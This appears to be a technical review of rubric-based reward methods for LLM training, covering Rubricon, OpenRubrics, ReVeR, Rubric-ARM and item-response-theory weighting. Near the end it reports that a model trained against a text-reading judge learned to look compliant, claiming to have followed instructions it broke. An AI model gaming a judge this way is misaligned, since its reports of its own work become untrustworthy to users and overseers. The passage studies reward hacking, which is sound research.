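The choice of draft may have so little effect because the two models are so far apart. Almost any reasonable criterion about substance will separate GPT-5.1 from a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. But the eight answers ranked in the test come mostly from much stronger models, and may differ in other ways. Noise from estimating the edge with only eight answers probably contributes too.

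Pruning added 0.013, but the table doesn't show how much of that came from the edge rule. In the team's two published worked examples, pruning removed eleven criteria, nine because they were shallow and two because they had a negative edge. On ACE, pruning in the first round lowered the correlation from 0.376 to 0.354, though that drop is smaller than the standard error.

Pooling all the criteria from the five drafts into one rubric, without selecting among them or removing duplicates, gave a correlation of 0.402, nearly as high as the full first round. The pooled rubric had 103 criteria on average, against about 27 after the first round. Much of Rubricon's advantage over simple pooling is therefore that its rubrics are shorter, which is valuable when a verifier has to check each criterion on every answer during training.

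### Training on HealthBench

For the training experiment, Tkachenko and colleagues split 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B in the same way for eight epochs, one on Rubricon's rubrics and one on RRD's, and scored both with the physicians' rubrics for the test prompts.

The model trained with Rubricon scored 0.739 and the one trained with RRD scored 0.708. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.021 to 0.043, reflects variation between prompts but not between training runs, so a repeat could give a somewhat different gap. The Rubricon score is 20.5% above the untrained model's, which must therefore have been about 0.61. Training with Rubricon thus improved the score by about a third more than training with RRD did.

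The lead persisted with two other verifiers, so the Rubricon model is unlikely to have merely learned to score well with one verifier. The absolute scores changed a lot, however, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answers only 0.571 and 0.536. Because the comparison is between two complete methods, it doesn't show whether the strong–weak edge contributed to the gain.

### When the stronger model isn't better

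The edge is based on the assumption that a stronger model's answer is likely to be better, which is usually reasonable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar assumption to train models on preference pairs, always labeling the stronger model's answer as better. In its mathematical analysis, the stronger model is better on average, but some individual pairs have the wrong label. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the capability gap between two models from the quality gap between two particular answers, and notes that pairs from the same two models can differ enormously. Because Rubricon calculates edges separately for each request, the stronger model's average advantage across many requests is only partly reassuring.

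Systematic differences in style are a worse problem than wrong labels, which mostly add noise. GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B are likely to differ in length, formatting and habits such as offering follow-up help. Suppose four of five GPT-5.1 emails to the landlord cite a housing statute and one of three Llama emails does. The statute criterion then has an edge of 0.47, the same as in the worked example, while the criterion about the boiler's failure has an edge of 0. Pruning can't remove the statute criterion on the basis of its edge, because the rule removes only criteria on which the weak model does better.

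The design may also reinforce GPT-5.1's habits. GPT-5.1 writes the drafts after reading its own answers, which then serve as the strong answers in the comparison. If it turns one of its habits into a criterion, its answers will meet that criterion and Llama's often won't. The test with expert rubrics is a partial check, since six of its eight models come from Anthropic and Google, and a rubric full of GPT-5.1's peculiarities would probably rank their answers poorly. Habits that all leading models share would be harder to detect.

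*Rubrics on Trial* shows how style can distort a rubric's judgments. The researchers kept the better answer short and gave the worse one more detail or Markdown formatting. Preference accuracy generally fell, most sharply for chat and safety requests. Rubricon's edge wouldn't reveal this weakness if the strong model's answers were also longer, because length and quality would both favor the strong model. A useful additional test would compare short answers from the strong model with long ones from the weak model, since a criterion that concerns content should keep its edge there.

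Shen and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, say they don't define quality by the stronger model's preference. They warn that it can fail where people value caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. For such requests they recommend switching the filter off, checking several strong models, or exempting the affected criteria.

*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, replaces the weak reference model with a ranking of 16 models. It removes a criterion if the two highest-scoring models fail it and the lowest-scoring model passes. This filter depends less on the peculiarities of one pair of models, but the ranking comes from the rubrics themselves, so it is circular in the same way as classical item analysis. *Prosa* also removes every criterion that all 16 models pass, which Rubricon doesn't always do.

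### Checking meaning before discrimination

Qian and colleagues measured the effect of selecting criteria only by how they behave on answers. They used 750 answer pairs from RubricBench and, for each request, six further answers of strong, medium and weak quality. From a pool of possible revisions to each rubric, they chose the ones that separated the six answers well and on which two judges agreed. They then repeated the selection after removing revisions that failed a check of meaning.

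| Selection method | Discrimination | Invalid criteria | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation, no selection | 0.511 | not applicable | 48.1% |
| Behaviour on answers only | 0.545 | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| Meaning first, then behaviour | 0.530 | 0% | 49.9% |

Selecting criteria by behaviour alone gave the highest discrimination, but 17.8% of the chosen criteria failed the check of meaning. Removing such criteria before selection kept more than half of the gain in discrimination and gave slightly better accuracy, though the differences in accuracy are small for 750 pairs. The failure rate then fell to 0% by design, since the method excludes whatever its own check rejects. The 17.8% is more informative because it suggests that selection by behaviour often favours criteria that don't fit the task, even when judges agree on how to apply them.

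Rubricon partly follows the safer order. Its first selection relies on the edge alone, but its later steps warn against over-constraint, which RubricHub's hardening prompt does not. When a model turns a fault or omission into a criterion, it must check whether an answer could reach the right result by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If so, it should drop the criterion or reduce its weight. That test would catch the demand for a proof by induction or an O(n) program. Another instruction forbids criteria that require specific facts unless the facts come from the request, follow from it or are common knowledge, since a verifier might otherwise reward invented details. Rubricon also tells its reviewers not to complain about missing advice on situations the user never described.

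For the same reason, Tkachenko and colleagues dropped a step that compared answers with an expert's reference answer and turned the differences into criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which could penalise other correct answers.

A published example shows that the instructions don't always work. Someone in a Nigerian village asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally, whether they need to travel for it, and whether a traditional remedy would do. Rubricon's final rubric includes a criterion that the answer list warning signs such as heavy bleeding, high fever or difficulty breathing. The user mentioned no wound or illness, so this looks like a caveat the reviewers should have left out. A doctor might still defend it, because people who want lidocaine usually have a medical reason.

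In the other example, the edge rule worked well. A user asked what to do for a friend who had eaten peanuts, had a swollen throat and was struggling to breathe. Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it by naming the condition as certain, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed by writing "could be anaphylaxis". Claude's answer scored higher on the physicians' rubric. Pruning removed the criterion because it had a negative edge. After all the removals, the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.42 to 0.93. The same rule could do harm if a patient's symptoms were ambiguous and the strong model was overconfident.

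Pruning also removed a criterion against reassuring the user that the friend could safely stay at home, and another against delaying the ambulance by driving to hospital. The check for shallow criteria flagged both, although it is supposed to spare necessary safety requirements. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future answers are unlikely to make mistakes that no current answer makes, and that a rubric can't list every possible error. The remaining criteria still require the answer to tell the user to call emergency services at once, which limits the harm from removing the other two.

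Rubricon recommends that human experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which should take far less time than writing them from scratch. The reviewers should see the removed criteria as well as the final rubric, because a doctor who reads only the final version may not notice that a warning is missing.

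## OpenRubrics and ReVeR: criteria from compared answers or from the task alone

Rubricon treats a stronger model's answers as the better ones. Another common stand-in for quality is a preference label, which marks one of two answers as better. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to build a large collection of rubrics and train a small model that writes new ones.

A year later, two of the same researchers presented ReVeR in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026). ReVeR's rubric writer sees the user's request but no answers. Liu and Wang further trained this writer by rewarding it when its rubrics agreed with preference labels, and they compared its criteria with experts' criteria before and after this training. Since only the rubric writer changed, the experiment directly tests how optimizing for discrimination affects a rubric.

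### How OpenRubrics turns a comparison into criteria

In OpenRubrics, GPT-4.1-mini reads a request with a preferred and a rejected answer. It first lists every explicit demand in the request, such as a word limit, as a *hard rule*. It then notes concrete reasons why the preferred answer is better and rewrites each as a *principle*, a general quality of good writing or reasoning. Principles can't mention names, facts or topics. For example, the model may note that the better answer correctly called Zeus a myth, but the rubric can't mention Zeus.

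In the landlord example, suppose both emails report the boiler's failure and its date, but only the preferred one cites a housing statute. Reporting the failure and giving its date become hard rules because the tenant asked for them, even though both emails do so. The rubric can't name the statute, but it could include a principle about supporting a request with authority.

Liu and Wang object that rubrics built from compared answers can overlook requirements that all the answers meet or all of them miss. The hard rules largely prevent this for explicit requirements, but not for implied ones. For example, if the tenant never mentioned arranging a repair but both emails ask the landlord to arrange one, neither the tenant's prompt nor the comparison suggests a criterion for asking.

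Next, a model judges the two answers using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the preference label. This filter is weak because a useless rubric passes half the time if the judge guesses, and more often if the judge can recognise the better answer without it. Many of the labels also come from models rather than people. For science and medicine, reward models picked the best and worst answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may inherit biases from these models and datasets.

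OpenRubrics trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write a rubric from the request alone and another to compare two answers using that rubric. The pair, called Rubric-RM, picked the preferred answer 70.1% of the time on average across ten tests, compared with 57.7% when Qwen3-8B did both jobs without this training. In one case, a user wanted a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose an answer that exceeded the limit, while Rubric-RM rejected it.

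### Rubric-ARM: training for agreement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, turned agreement with the label from a filter into a training goal. Their system, Rubric-ARM, trains the judge while the rubric generator stays fixed, then the generator while the judge stays fixed, and repeats. In both phases the main reward is

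R = 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer, and 0 otherwise

Average accuracy on the same ten tests rose from Rubric-RM's 70.1% to 74.8%. When Xu and colleagues trained the generator first in each cycle, the average was 72.4%, which suggests that an undertrained judge gives the generator poor feedback. A better judge could have raised accuracy with the same rubrics, so the gain over Rubric-RM doesn't show that the rubrics improved.

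### ReVeR: criteria from the request alone

ReVeR's generator also writes hard rules and principles, but it learns from rubrics written from the request alone. Before listing criteria, it identifies what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how an answer could seem relevant but still fail.

Its instructions set five tests for a criterion, which must follow from the request or the type of task, allow for substantively different good answers, remain useful for unseen answers, capture a real condition of success or failure, and be necessary and distinct from the others. The second test would exclude the housing statute and the demand for an O(n) program. None of the tests requires two actual answers to differ on the criterion, so one that every competent answer meets can stay.

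The prompt's advice to tie vague adjectives to observable behaviour works against the second test. Its model criterion for an analytical tone suggests avoiding "I", "my" and exclamation marks, but an answer can be analytical and still contain the word "I".

To create training examples, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a rubric from each request and then scored the preferred and rejected answers separately. Liu and Wang kept an example only if the preferred answer scored higher, which left 30,310 of 41,388. The rejected answer scored higher in 74% of the discarded examples, and the two answers tied in almost 20%.

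The labels could therefore remove a rubric but not change its wording. They still affected which rubrics the generator learned from, since the filter removed a sensible rubric if it disagreed with a questionable label. But the filter kept or removed whole rubrics, so a criterion that both answers met stayed as long as another criterion separated them.

Liu and Wang trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on these examples, one as generator and one as judge. On eleven preference tests, which only partly overlap with the earlier ten, ReVeR averaged 68.1%, compared with 57.0% for the untrained model, 63.9% for Rubric-RM and 66.3% for Rubric-ARM. These systems also differ in their base models, training data and judges, so the source of the criteria may not fully explain ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM. A cleaner comparison would vary only whether the generator is given answers.

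### Hard rules before principles

ReVeR's judge gives each hard rule a score of 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. The total is

S = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

If there are no principles, the second term is zero. Even perfect principle scores add only 100/101, just under 1, so principles affect the ranking only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

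For example, suppose the rubric for the landlord email has two principles and two hard rules, which require the email to mention the failure and the date. An email that meets both rules but scores 20 and 30 on the principles gets 2 + 50/202 ≈ 2.25. An email that leaves out the date but scores 100 on both principles gets 1 + 200/202 ≈ 1.99.

This ordering limits the harm from an irrelevant principle, because the principle can never outweigh a missing date. It also makes a mistaken hard rule more harmful, because the rule overrides every principle. The ordering gives less protection against irrelevant principles in GRPO training. If all the answers in a group meet the same hard rules, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even small differences in the principle scores, as happened with the "Answer:" line in RubricHub's triangle rubric.

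### The generator before and after preference training

In the second stage of training, Liu and Wang kept the judge fixed and used 7,118 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The generator wrote five rubrics for each request, and the judge scored both answers with each rubric. A valid rubric earned

r = 1 if S(preferred answer) > S(rejected answer), and 0 otherwise

A tie therefore received zero reward, just like a wrong ranking. The generator was still given only the request, so it couldn't copy details from the answers, and any change in its criteria came from the reward.

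To measure rubric fidelity, Liu and Wang used RubricBench, whose experts wrote criteria from the request without seeing any answers. A model decided whether each generated criterion meant the same as one of the experts' criteria. *Recall* is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers, and *precision* is the share of generated criteria that match an expert one. They combine into

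F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

The comparison covers 419 chat requests and 123 instruction-following requests, with three rubrics for each. Liu and Wang calculated F1 for each rubric and then averaged the scores, so the averages below don't exactly satisfy the F1 formula.

| Measure (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of eleven tests | 68.1 | 69.1 |
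| Preference accuracy with five judgements per answer | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| Chat: recall | 31.1 | 27.4 |
| Chat: precision | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Chat: F1 | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Instruction following: recall | 47.2 | 39.2 |
| Instruction following: precision | 48.3 | 39.0 |
| Instruction following: F1 | 46.3 | 38.1 |

The gain in accuracy is small and uneven. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.4% on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench but fell from 75.3% to 69.6% on a test of whether answers stay on topic. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so another run might not reproduce a one-point gain. The fall in fidelity is much larger and appears in all six measures.

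Judging each answer five times and averaging the scores was a better way to raise accuracy. It added 5.4 points with the original generator and left its rubrics unchanged. With five judgements, preference training added only 0.3 points, so a developer who can run the extra judgements would gain very little from training the generator in this way.

### How ties favour vague criteria

Suppose two emails both report the boiler's failure and its date. A rubric with only those two hard rules gives each email a score of 2, and the generator gets no reward because they tie. If it adds a principle scored from 0 to 100, the emails will almost never tie. Even a principle that picks the winner at random raises the expected reward from 0 to about 0.5. The generator can therefore increase its reward by adding a principle unrelated to what the tenant wanted.

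The generator changed as expected from this incentive. After the extra training, hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% of the criteria on chat and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction following. Rubrics stayed about the same length, so principles largely replaced hard rules. Ties also fell, from 3.5% to 0.9% of the chat pairs and from 4.1% to 1.4% of the instruction-following pairs.

Many of the expert criteria that the new rubrics no longer covered were explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish, using only capital letters, putting six asterisks before the final summary, and following the rhyme scheme of a limerick. If both answers in a pair are in Spanish, checking the language does not help distinguish them, so it does not increase the generator's reward. It can even lose the generator its reward, because one wrong verdict on a hard rule outweighs all the principles. But when a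 rubric without this check is used to grade other answers, it would not penalize one for being in English.

This loss barely affected preference accuracy on the same requests, which went from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following. Fewer ties helped, but more of the decisions now came from principles, which are less reliable than hard rules. On instruction following, after the extra training, the preferred answer won 77.1% of the pairs decided by hard rules but only 46.5% of those decided by principles.

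That second figure is below chance, probably because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), when building *RubricBench*, looked for pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Across all the preference tests, principles favoured the preferred answer in 58–59% of the pairs that tied on hard rules. They carry some information about quality, but they seem prone to favouring a worse answer when it is more polished.

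Ties explain only part of the decline. When Liu and Wang pooled all the chat criteria, precision had fallen by 8.0 points. Only 2.0 points came from the larger share of principles, while 5.1 came from principles matching the experts' criteria less often than before. The wording had become more generic, with the share of criteria containing "accurately" rising from 1.9% to 7.2% and the share containing "explicitly" falling from 4.8% to 1.6%. This is probably because criteria about accuracy and good organisation can separate answers to many different requests, while a criterion about Spanish is useful for very few. The reward had no fidelity term to keep the specific criteria in place.

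Rubric-ARM's judge, by contrast, compares two answers directly and always picks a winner, so ties can't occur. Its generator was also trained to agree with preferences, yet its F1 is slightly higher than Rubric-RM's, at 23.6 against 22.8 on chat and 34.9 against 32.2 on instruction following. Its recall is about three points lower, but its precision is higher. The two systems come from separate training runs, so this is only weak evidence that removing ties protects fidelity. ReVeR also started with higher fidelity, and even after preference training its F1 remained above that of both older systems.

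### Other ways to handle ties

Scoring answers separately with yes/no criteria can produce many ties. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline in which GPT-4.1-mini writes the rubric and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges. On pairs from IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the pipeline chose the better answer 66.2% of the time when the judge was given both answers together and 33.6% when it scored them separately. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the separately scored pairs were probably ties that counted as errors.

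Their remedy replaces each yes/no verdict with a margin:

d = probability the judge gives to "true" − probability it gives to "false"

If the judge assigns "true" a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.80 for another, and the rest to "false", the margins between the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. Both answers meet the criterion, but they no longer tie. Jiang and colleagues also penalise long or repetitive rubrics, which should discourage the generator from adding criteria just to separate answers. But a difference in margins may reflect the judge's confidence rather than the quality of the answers. If two emails both state the date, the one that states it more prominently will get the higher score.

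Another remedy is to reward the rubric for more than distinguishing between answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a generator whose reward combines agreement with human preferences, a penalty for invalid format and a model's rating of the rubric's quality. This rating could lower the reward for a rubric that omits the requirement to write in Spanish, if the rating model detects the omission.

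### How far to trust the fidelity scores

The matching model can fail to match criteria that mean nearly the same thing. For the request "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The model matched this to the original generator's criterion that the answer be organised, coherent and easy to follow, but not to the later generator's criterion that the answer be clear and organised enough to follow without specialised knowledge. If the first is a match, the second arguably is too.

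The matcher matched the original rubric to three of the experts' five criteria and the later rubric to only one. A more lenient reader might match the later rubric to four, because it also requires the answer to stay on topic and include actionable steps. The choice of matcher could therefore reverse the result for this request.

The later generator also added examples to its criteria much more often, with the share of principles that include one rising from 39% to 62%. For drinking water, for instance, it gave posture, swallowing rhythm and breath control as examples of actionable steps. Hard rules with an example matched an expert criterion 37.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for those without. Some of these examples may only confuse the matcher, but others could lead a judge to expect details that a good answer doesn't need.

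The experts' rubrics aren't perfect either. In one request, the user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. The expert rubric also requires a continuous paragraph without lists, which the user never mentioned. A generator that correctly left this out would lose recall. Because the experts worked from the request alone, the comparison also suits ReVeR's method better than a method based on compared answers.

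These problems make it uncertain how far F1 fell, but it probably did fall. The shift from hard rules to principles doesn't depend on the matcher, and differences in wording can't explain why a requirement to write in Spanish disappears.

Covering the experts' criteria also seems to matter when requests contain many explicit demands. On instruction following, the later generator's rubrics identified the preferred answer in 37.0% of cases when they covered no expert criterion, 63.6% when they covered two and 72.0% when they covered three. This could be because some requests are easier both to write criteria for and to judge. On chat, accuracy showed no such pattern and stayed between 45% and 58% at every level of coverage.

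### Errors in the rubric and errors in the judge

A good rubric can still give a wrong result if the judge applies it badly. In the college example, ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote the same hard rule about the letter p. One answer contained 16 p's and the other 13. ReVeR's judge can run short Python programs, so it counted the letters and preferred the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only reads the text, and it chose the answer with 13 every time, once on the grounds that only this answer met the requirement.

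In another case the fault was in the rubric. A user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric over-constrained the answer by requiring it to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, which was based on a guess, since the user hadn't said the 120,000 was annual. ReVeR's rubric accepted either a request for the missing information or a calculation with stated assumptions, as long as the arithmetic was correct.

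One answer asked for the interest rate. The other assumed 3% a year and gave a total of $336,960.71, when the correct figure is $291,271.50. Rubric-ARM preferred the answer with the wrong total because it supplied a number. ReVeR preferred the one that asked for the rate, as the experts did.

Overall scores combine both kinds of error, so much of ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM on tests of precise instructions may come from the Python tool. The experiment on generator training is easier to interpret because both versions of ReVeR used the same judge, and the F1 comparison used none.

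### What models learned from the rewards

Liu and Wang also tested each system by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers chosen in advance. The table shows scores on three tests of following explicit instructions (IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF) and on Arena-Hard. The IFEval column averages the scores from four scoring methods, and the Arena-Hard column averages the ordinary and style-controlled scores.

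| Training method and reward | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.0 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.3 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| DPO, ReVeR before preference training | 81.7 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| DPO, ReVeR after preference training | 82.3 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 73.8 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 51.8 |
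| GRPO, ReVeR before preference training | 81.1 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| GRPO, ReVeR after preference training | 80.9 | 37.8 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

The more faithful generator did better under DPO (57.9 versus 57.4) and worse under GRPO (56.6 versus 57.4). With one training run for each, neither difference is convincing. MulDimIF scores fell by two to three points under both methods, as expected if the later rubrics checked fewer explicit demands. But IFBench also tests explicit demands, and its score rose by 3.8 points under GRPO.

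The two generators were also equally good at choosing the best of sixteen answers from the untrained model. With either one, the chosen answers scored 85.1% on IFEval and 60.3% on MulDimIF.

Liu and Wang conclude that rubric fidelity, preference accuracy and usefulness in training are distinct properties that developers should measure separately. Their clearest evidence is Rubric-ARM, which was more accurate than Rubric-RM on the preference tests. But the model trained with Rubric-ARM under GRPO averaged 51.8, compared with 55.1 for the model trained with Rubric-RM and 53.9 for the model before training.

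The model trained with Rubric-ARM had learned to look compliant. Its ordinary Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but its style-controlled score rose by only 2.5 points. On the strictest IFEval measure, it followed every instruction in 63.4% of requests, down from 72.1% before training. Of its 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from 1. On MulDimIF, the model broke 63% of the capitalization requirements, up from 4%.

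Much of the damage came from text that the model added around its answers. IFEval also has a lenient measure that allows for an extra first or last line and for Markdown emphasis. On that measure, the model followed every instruction in 75.4% of requests, up slightly from 74.5% before training.

The judge is more likely than the rubrics to be the cause of this behaviour. A judge that only reads an answer may accept the answer's claim to meet a word limit, while a program that counts the words is unaffected by the claim. But Rubric-RM's judge also compares answers by reading them, and the model trained with it made only one such claim on IFEval. Swapping the judges while keeping the rubrics fixed would help separate the effects of the two.

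Xu and colleagues got a different result when they ran GRPO with Rubric-ARM. Starting from the same Qwen model, they raised the strictest IFEval score from 72.5% to 76.2%. Liu and Wang used twice the learning rate and a penalty one-tenth as strong for drifting from the original model. Those settings would make it easier for a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses, though the two runs may differ in other ways.

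## Item response theory: weighting criteria by how well they discriminate

Rubricon uses discrimination to choose between rubrics, and ReVeR's preference training rewards a rubric writer for it. Discrimination can also determine how much weight each criterion gets and which criteria are worth checking. Item response theory, the main statistical framework for large-scale school tests, can be used for both, and two methods from 2026 apply it to rubrics.

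### The two-parameter model

The model gives the probability that an answer of quality θ meets a criterion:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises around b. A criterion that every answer meets has a D of zero, but it can still have a high a and be too easy for the answers being graded. This is close to Woodson's view of such questions.

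A verdict on the criterion provides this much information about θ:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is highest, at a²/4, when P is one half, and it approaches zero when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. If the criteria are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated quality is 1/√(total information).

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a model check search results against five fixed criteria, then fitted a and b to its verdicts. The table uses three of these criteria as an example, and its last three columns show the formula's results at three levels of quality.

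| Criterion | a | b | I at θ = −2.5 | I at θ = 0.5 | I at θ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the right topic | 1.17 | −2.57 | 0.342 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Answers the question directly | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.031 | 0.331 | 0.049 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.114 |

Each criterion is most informative for documents whose level, θ, is close to the criterion's difficulty. At θ = 3.5, 99.9% of documents are on topic, so checking the topic is almost useless. The depth criterion has the lowest discrimination (a) of the three, but it is the most informative for these documents because only 39% of them meet it. Choosing criteria by a alone would therefore be a mistake.

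### Scoring the pattern of verdicts

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the usual weighted sum with an estimate of θ. In its method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), a small network predicts each criterion's a and b from the prompt and the criterion. RRT then finds the θ that best fits an answer's whole pattern of verdicts and uses it as the reward in GRPO. After each training step, RRT updates the network with the new verdicts, because a criterion becomes easier as the model improves.

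With the formula above, a serves directly as a weight. If θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate satisfies

a₁P₁(θ) + … + aₖPₖ(θ) + θ = a₁c₁ + … + aₖcₖ

where cⱼ is again the verdict on criterion j, 1 or 0. The left side is the same function for every answer and rises with θ, so the answer with the larger sum on the right gets the higher estimate. The rubric writer's own weights play no part. An essential criterion with an a of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as an optional one with an a of 2.

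RRT uses a slightly different curve, the cumulative normal distribution, which makes a criterion's difficulty matter too. Meeting a hard criterion raises the estimate more than meeting an easy one, and failing an easy criterion lowers it more than failing a hard one. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards. In groups of eight answers, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts.

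Gunjal and colleagues weight criteria by importance, while RRT weights them by how much a verdict reveals about the quality that the criteria share. Whether an answer includes a warning that could save a patient's life may be very important but reveal little about the rest of the answer.

### What RRT gained in training

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the verifier: RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, the science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and RubricBench. Before training, the model met an average of 71.0% of the criteria on test prompts. Training with ordinary weighted sums raised this to 73.4%, and RRT raised it to 75.1%. POW3R, which keeps the weighted sum but gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ, reached 74.3%.

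The advantage did not carry over to two other models. RRT scored 59.2% against 59.4% for ordinary training on Qwen3.5-2B, and 53.8% against 53.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain on the first model could partly be luck. RRT did produce shorter answers in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On Qwen3.5-2B, the typical answer grew by 22% during training with RRT and by 134% with ordinary training.

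RRT's advantage on RubricHub's prompts was clearest for criteria that the untrained model usually failed. HealthBench is a better test because some of RubricHub's strict criteria are arbitrary. The model trained with RRT scored 60.9% on HealthBench, compared with 59.8% for the model trained the ordinary way.

Discrimination itself seems to contribute little. In one test, Yazdani and colleagues predicted each verdict on an answer from the answer's other verdicts. When each criterion had its own discrimination parameter *a*, a met criterion got a higher predicted probability than an unmet one 79.5% of the time. When *a* was fixed at 1 for all criteria, the figure was 79.4%. Most of the predictive power therefore came from difficulty and the answer's estimated quality.

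### Judging fewer criteria

The same model can reduce the amount of judging needed. RRT checks one criterion on all the answers in a group, updates its estimate of each answer's quality, and then picks the unchecked criterion that provides the most total information at those estimates. It repeats this until it has used up a fixed budget.

Limiting grading to half the criteria cut verifier calls on medical prompts from 7,685 to 3,916 per training step and made each step about a quarter shorter. The trained model's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the 73.4% from ordinary training on full rubrics. Ordinary training on a random half of the criteria scored 2.3 points lower, losing nearly all the benefit of training.

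Much of this resilience came from RRT's reward rather than its choice of criteria. RRT with a random half of the criteria scored about 73.0%, so choosing them by information added no more than half a point. Reproducing the rewards from full judging also took more checks than the headline saving suggests. To reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full-rubric advantages, RRT had to check 79% of the criteria, compared with 90% for random selection. Choosing by a² alone required 87%, and on two of the four datasets it saved nothing over random selection.

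Skipping easy criteria carries much the same risk as deleting them. In these experiments, the network stayed fixed when RRT judged only part of each rubric, so RRT could keep skipping the boiler criterion even after emails stopped mentioning the boiler.

### CalibratedRubric's bank of criteria

*CalibratedRubric*, from the companies FinStep and StepFun, uses the two-parameter model to build a small, reusable bank of criteria for comparing AI systems. An earlier method from the same group kept a criterion only if all the verifiers agreed on every system's answer and the systems' results differed. That rule becomes harsher as a benchmark grows. If K verifiers each make errors at rate ε, independently, the share of criteria on which they agree for all M systems is

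[(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ]ᴹ

With three verifiers and an error rate of 4.5%, about 25% of criteria survive when there are ten systems, 6.5% when there are twenty and 0.4% when there are forty, even though the criteria are the same.

The new method scores each criterion as (1 + number of answers on which all verifiers agree) / (2 + number of answers). At the strictest threshold tested, 0.80, a criterion with agreement on 12 of 13 answers passes with a score of 0.87, while one with agreement on 10 of 13 fails with 0.73. The method then fits a and b to the remaining criteria and adds criteria to the bank one at a time, favouring those that measure levels of quality the bank doesn't yet measure well. Finally, it weights the chosen criteria by their average information.

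On requests for financial decision support, the bank needed 49 criteria to rank fifteen systems in line with a reference ranking, while random selection needed 131. For requests about financial evidence, the numbers were 28 and 51. The reference rankings came from other criteria in the same pools, so a bias across a whole pool would affect both rankings and leave the agreement high.

Filtering by verifier agreement raised Cohen's kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on a set of legal tasks. But across the legal criteria, verifiers' agreement with each other correlated only weakly with their agreement with people (0.127). On the financial tasks, where the reference labels came from another model, the correlations were 0.56 to 0.59.

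Estimating a separate discrimination for every criterion was again hard to justify. In five of the six datasets, standard statistical tests supported a simpler model in which all criteria share one value of a. With only fifteen systems, a criterion that all the better ones meet and all the worse ones fail has no finite best estimate of a. The statute criterion in the landlord example, with a D of 1, is such a case. *CalibratedRubric* restrains these estimates with a prior that puts 95% of its weight between about 0.4 and 2.7, but the statute criterion's estimate would still be among the highest.

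### When the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. They also assume local independence, meaning that once an answer's quality is known, its result on one criterion does not help predict its result on another. *CalibratedRubric* proposes a rough check for a second underlying quality but leaves a full test of either assumption to later work.

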